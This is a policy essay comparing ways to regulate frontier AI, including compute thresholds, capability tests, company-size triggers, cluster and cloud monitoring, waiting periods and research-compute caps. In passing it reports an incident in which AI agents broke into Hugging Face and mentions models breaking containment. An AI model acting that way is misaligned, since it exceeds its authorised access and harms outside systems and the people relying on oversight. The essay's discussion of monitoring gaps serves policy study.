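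Keeping the lower threshold now looks like the better choice. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave 10^26 FLOP as a ceiling for most of the year's Claude models, and that figure includes post-training, according to a forum post (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, those models, including some that advanced the frontier, would have lost their automatic coverage. The Commission could still have designated them one at a time, but it would have had to make the case for each, whereas the presumption puts that burden on the provider.

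A threshold that rises on a schedule gives companies more certainty, but the schedule depends on a forecast of how fast training runs will grow. Suppose a law sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and raises it fivefold every year. If the largest run then grows only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold overtakes it after about three years and four months, and the law no longer covers any new model.

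A relative threshold avoids this because it moves with the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, or basing it on the trend across several large runs, which would make it less sensitive to one unusual model. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the first option would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 would be above it. If another company then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would double to 10^26 and the smaller model would fall below it, even though it would be no safer than before.

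A law that sets its threshold relative to the largest training run could keep a model covered once it has qualified, even if later runs raise the threshold. Secrecy is harder to solve. Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so a developer couldn't work out the threshold alone, and the regulator would have to collect the figures and announce a number. A relative threshold can also miss the most capable models if their developers use compute efficiently and a less efficient rival does the largest training run.

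California's process for adjusting its law is slower. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to make any change. This slow pace lets companies plan around the threshold. However, as the table shows, the gap between the frontier and the original capability grows 225-fold in two years of delay.

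### Incidents below the threshold

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents that involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. For other foundation models, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Given McCandlish's statement, this is a serious gap. Reporting seems to be voluntary for most of the year's Claude models, although Anthropic is one of the companies that lawmakers most wanted to cover.

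Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute of every model involved in the attacks of July 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap affected them. A lower threshold might not have made those incidents reportable, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California would probably need to change both the threshold and the definition to be sure of hearing about a similar attack.

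The legislature foresaw part of this. It wrote in its findings, included in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. It did not foresee that models below the compute threshold can come from the largest companies and be at the frontier.

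### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill would use the EU's compute threshold instead of California's. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would count as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress.

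*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the American law firm Baker Botts, describes the duties the bill would impose. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

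The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of it causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies would therefore have to test and report based on training compute, but the government would need evidence of danger to stop a model. Heim and Koessler recommend this division.

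Many people who want strong safety laws disliked the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A lower compute threshold covers more models, but that achieves little if the checks are poor.

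Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, accepted some of the criticism and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement in which Cimino said the damage and casualty figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino also pointed out that the draft would require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the model was above the compute threshold. Mowshowitz welcomed the power to halt a company's internal use of a model, but thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court later.

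David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected for the opposite reason. He wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups. On 30 November he argued, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, that the threshold is about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models, and that rich laboratories could more easily afford to comply than small ones.

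A threshold of 10^25 on its own has the problem Sacks describes. A start-up that raises $50 million can already afford a $19 million training run, and the price is falling. His comparison with the leading models is less persuasive. 10^27 is plausible for the largest runs, but if McCandlish is right, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than ten times the threshold.

Lawmakers could answer Sacks by exempting small companies. Baker Botts says that the June 2026 framework behind the bill would apply only to developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the final bill keeps those criteria, the start-up with $50 million would have no duties under it. Most of Silicon Valley would also be exempt, because few companies train such large models. Most build products on models that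 other companies have trained.

Company-size tests address the concern about start-ups better than a higher compute threshold would. Raising the threshold to 10^26 exempts small companies, but it also exempts efficient models from companies as large as Anthropic. Size tests also have drawbacks, because a company can pass $500 million in revenue in the middle of a year and then face a full set of duties. A business whose AI revenue triples every year from $20 million would reach that level in just under three years. A small company can also train a dangerous model. California's two levels handle that risk better than a complete exemption would, because a small developer above the compute threshold still has to report serious incidents.

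## Regulating by capability, company, hardware or pace

A government that doesn't want to regulate by training compute can instead regulate models that show dangerous capabilities in tests, companies above a certain size, or the owners of large clusters of chips. It can also limit how fast companies improve their models. Growth in compute affects each approach differently.

| Basis of the rule | What officials measure | Who must act | What growth in compute does |
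|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Developers of models that pass | More models pass each year, and tests become too easy |
| Company | AI revenue or research spending | Companies above the threshold | The same spending buys more capability each year |
| Hardware | Cluster size and hours of chip use | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | The largest clusters get easier to find, but small ones can do more |
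| Inference | How much a model runs, and for whom | Companies that host models | Any given level of performance needs less compute to run |
| Pace | Waiting time, or the share of compute used for research | Companies that use AI to build AI | A fixed share allows more research each year |

### Testing for dangerous skills

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on a test of capability and sets no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmarking secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test,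 but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the test is.

Developers choose whether to take part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. This part of the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

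The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills. So federal policy is less voluntary in practice than the order alone suggests.

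A capability test can detect a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. That is an advantage over a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which most Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall below.

The main weakness is that a company may already be using the model by the time it is tested. If Anthropic had released its July 2026 model that November, a 30-day review before release would have started about three months after training ended. A review tied to release could also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

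In his November essay, Amodei proposes checking for risks earlier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. A company could cross a threshold only if its safeguards had improved to match, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

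Setting a capability threshold is difficult partly because test scores are uncertain. If the threshold is 50% on a test of 100 tasks, a model that would complete 55% of all such tasks still has about a 13% chance of scoring below it. With 1,000 tasks, the chance falls below 0.1%, but long, realistic tasks are expensive to create.

Tests also become too easy, as METR's software tasks did when models passed a time horizon of 16 hours. The warning-time formula can be used to calculate how long a test will stay useful. If a test's longest tasks are eight times as long as those the best model can complete, models will reach its limit after three doublings. That takes 21 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and 12 months if it doubles every four. Regulators would have to pay for new tests continually.

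Falling training costs add to regulators' work. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls 4.5-fold a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1.1 million in three years, and far more developers could afford it.

### Rules for whole companies

Entity-based regulation applies to a company and can cover everything it does with advanced AI, including experiments, security and models it never releases. Banking supervision works similarly, and Amodei uses it as a model for his proposal to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

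Regulating by company is appropriate for the leading developers because much of the risk no longer comes from any single released model. In 2024, final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development. A company may also use thousands of agents, running on several models, in its own research. A supervisor responsible for the whole company can ask about all of this without first deciding which model crossed a threshold.

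When legal duties attach to models, it is less clear whether they cover a company's internal use. Toby Ord argued that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market. But Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a legal analysis according to which the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. Even if that interpretation is right, nobody has worked out in much detail how the duties would apply.

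California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the $500 million revenue test leaves about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, subject to the law's fuller duties. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), relies more heavily on company size. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) says the act would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in California and exceed certain measures of scale.

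Whether a rule measures revenue or research spending affects which companies it covers. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would escape a revenue test but not a spending test. A software company with large AI sales might meet the revenue test even though it only builds products on other companies' models, so lawmakers usually add a second condition, such as having trained a very large model.

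A company that trains its models more efficiently stays covered as long as its revenue or research budget is large. But a fixed sum buys more compute every year. At the same rates of progress in chips and algorithms, $1 billion would buy as much effective compute in three years as about $89 billion buys now. A company just below the threshold could then do work that only the largest developers can do today. This main weakness of company triggers makes them a poor way to catch a small developer with a dangerous model.

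Evaluators also need good access. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised them the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that requiring risk reports would achieve much with a company that didn't take them seriously. A supervisor with legal powers could demand more than evaluators who rely on a company's invitation.

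### Registering clusters and watching the cloud

A government can also require companies to report large clusters before it knows what they will be used to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Samar Ansari, 2026) describes how President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did this for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster at that computing threshold would have about 100,000 H100 chips and, running at 30% of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days.

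A cluster a tenth of that size would not need reporting, but it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in the same 39 days. So a register of clusters shows where the largest runs could take place, but it can't replace a count of the compute a model used.

Cloud companies can help count how much compute each customer uses because they already record the number of chips and the hours of use. One proposal would have them warn the regulator when a customer reaches a set fraction of a compute threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30% of peak speed, a warning at half the threshold would come after about 47 million. The cloud company wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

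Ansari rated how close 20 such mechanisms are to practical use. The ratings for five ways of monitoring compute are:

| Mechanism | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job is probably training | Usable now with cooperative providers |
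| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term, needs engineering work |
| Meters on chips | How many operations each chip performs | Needs research and development |

Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when operators cooperated. Power use is a cruder sign, because climate simulations and other scientific work also need a lot of electricity. The biggest gap in cloud records is companies' own data centres, where some leading developers train their models. A regulator would need direct reports from those companies, and a way to combine records when a customer uses several clouds.

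Meters built into chips could fill some of these gaps. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but they are meant for finding faults, not for giving regulators proof. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Faster growth in compute would help meters on new chips cover most of the world's AI computing power sooner. If that computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would provide only 16% of the total after two years, compared with 44% if it grew 1.5-fold a year. But work on the meters has to start first, and Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes such a requirement practical, may not last.

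### Overseeing large-scale inference

Hardware rules written for training can miss a lot of inference. At 30% of peak speed, a thousand H100s, a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order, could in principle run about 2,400 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, each reading 800 tokens and writing 100 every second. Memory limits would reduce that number, and the best models are probably larger. Still, OpenAI's July evaluation involved only about 1,200 agents, so a dangerous number of agents may need far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

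Oversight would therefore depend mainly on companies that host models. They could check the identity of large customers, keep records of heavy use, and watch for signs of misuse. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of overseeing inference and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial products. The underlying technology exists, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it as it stands. The ratings assume a cooperative host and are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and gave exactly the same rating for five.

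Inference is harder to supervise than training because a regulator would have to monitor an enormous number of small requests instead of a few long jobs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a customer's total chip-hours. No host can monitor an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own computer.

A threshold based on inference compute would also go out of date quickly. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as some estimates suggest, a customer will be able to run much more capable systems under the same compute limit within a year or two. Identity checks and incident reports seem more useful than a numerical limit.

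### A wait before AI builds its successor

Other proposals would slow the use of AI to improve AI even before any model fails a test. Amodei wants the law to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. He opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

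The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes Amodei's main proposal, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Diario TI adds that the wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, that safety research would be exempt, and that a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

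If each model could build the next one instantly and without human help, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26.

The wait would have a smaller effect while people still do much of the work. The table gives the average research speed of a hypothetical company that trains a better model every 120 days and uses the older one for research until the wait ends. A value of 1 is the speed without AI help.

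| Speed with the older model | Speed with the newer model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 90-day wait slows research by only 9% in the first case, which is closer to the speed-up that METR's findings suggest, and by 60% in the second. The proposal would therefore slow research only slightly if AI adds modestly to it, and would slow it most when a new model is much better than the last. Amodei compares the proposal to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

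In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggested a longer delay, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can, while a 90-day-old model can handle tasks about 60% as long.

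Either rule requires an auditor to distinguish research that makes models more capable from safety work, and many projects do both. Amodei's version also requires someone to decide which models are "much more capable". A company that released many small improvements might never trigger the wait, unless the rule compared each new model with one from several months earlier.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay let the company move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Nobody outside the company has assessed how serious those problems were, but the example suggests that a short delay can allow useful work.

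### Capping the compute used for research

California may limit the compute that AI systems use for AI research. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a "power to cap" recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report quarterly how they divide their compute, including the share used by AIs doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

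The wider plan would also let officials order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that auditors would need a state licence, and that the state might assign them so that companies don't choose their own. The plan would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

None of this is law yet, and the cap may not survive. When Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan, he mentioned its standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown power, but not the cap. Wiblin expects companies to challenge such laws in court on grounds of free speech, due process and the limits on California's power to regulate activity beyond its borders.

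State laws may also take effect too late. A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. An urgency law could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

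*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from two members of the AI Futures Project, details how a cap could work. Companies would log all their computing work, convert it to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort it by purpose. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any research that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety.

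In their example, a company without pacing uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, including 2% for serving customers whose conversations it later uses for training. With pacing, research falls to 20% of compute, and serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. A company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would use 340,000 of them for research instead of about 1.1 million.

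That is a 3.3-fold cut, but a fixed percentage cap would mostly cause a one-off delay, because growth would quickly undo the cut. If the company's total compute quadrupled each year, 20% of the new total would match the original 66% after about ten months. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take about 16 months. The regulator would have to lower the cap from 20% to 5% after one year, and to about 1% after two, to keep the amount of research compute constant while the total quadrupled annually.

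Lifland and colleagues' August proposal was stricter. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether every project was really about safety. The government would measure progress, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the shares accordingly.

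They also describe a more ambitious system in which independent assessors estimate how much danger each company creates. Their example limit is a 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year. Nobody can measure such a risk that precisely, so a cap on research compute looks much easier to enforce.

### Treaty ceilings and an outright ban

Several proposals would limit training runs by international treaty. Ansari's hardware study describes one that combines a cap on the number of operations with chip registers and licences that work offline. Another would create an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with an agreement on secure chips. The agency would have to verify compliance in countries that don't trust one another, but the methods best suited to that, such as meters on chips, are among the least developed.

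A fixed ceiling would go out of date just as a fixed threshold does. If governments agreed on 10^27 FLOP and efficiency kept tripling every year, a run at the ceiling three years later would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Limiting large experiments might slow the search for better methods, but it wouldn't stop companies from using more compute at inference. A treaty that aimed to hold capability steady would have to lower the ceiling or cover inference as well.

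Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, with a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wants to ban any AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Growth in compute doesn't make such a ban obsolete, because the ban applies to a level of capability. But officials would have to recognise that level, preferably before anyone reaches it, and there is no accepted test for whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Enforcement would probably need a simpler trigger, such as a compute ceiling or a limit on AI-run research.

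### Objections to slowing down

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American there was "zero chance" that companies would slow down, even without considering China, because Elon Musk would never agree. Musk did endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but endorsing a slowdown is easier than slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is a good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily. It is also the main reason to make a limit compulsory, since every American developer would then face the same rule.

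Enforcement would still depend on definitions and on qualified evaluators, who are scarce. Representative Ro Khanna wants companies to face liability or criminal penalties when their AI breaks the law, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harms that no rule had anticipated. Amodei agrees that following safety rules shouldn't protect a company from liability, but thinks liability isn't enough by itself, since a company that caused a large enough disaster couldn't pay for the damage.

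Limits on pace could also give officials and large companies too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Like Qureshi and Sacks, he worries that the leading companies would use the rules to keep others out. A fixed waiting period partly answers these objections because it leaves officials little to decide, but they would have much more discretion if they could extend the wait or judge when a risk is unacceptable. Lifland and colleagues accept that their system of risk assessments would be especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

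Competition with China is the objection with the most political support. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that hasty rules would smother innovation and that the United States would "lose the race to China". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Based on the figures in the waiting-period table, a 90-day wait would set American companies back about one month a year in the modest case and about seven in the extreme case. If China didn't slow down at all, the extreme case could erase most or all of the lead within a year.

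Amodei's answer is to combine the wait with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. In the modest case, the United States would lose too little for the objection to have much force. In the extreme case, it would give up its lead to avoid building systems that improve themselves faster than people can check them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely those systems are to escape control and whether China could build them soon afterwards.

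Which benefits are lost also depends on the type of limit. A permanent ban on superintelligent AI would rule out whatever only such a system could achieve, possibly including some medical advances. Moving compute from research to customers delays better models but lets people use existing ones more. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute available to customers more than doubles, which could lower prices or relieve a shortage of chips.
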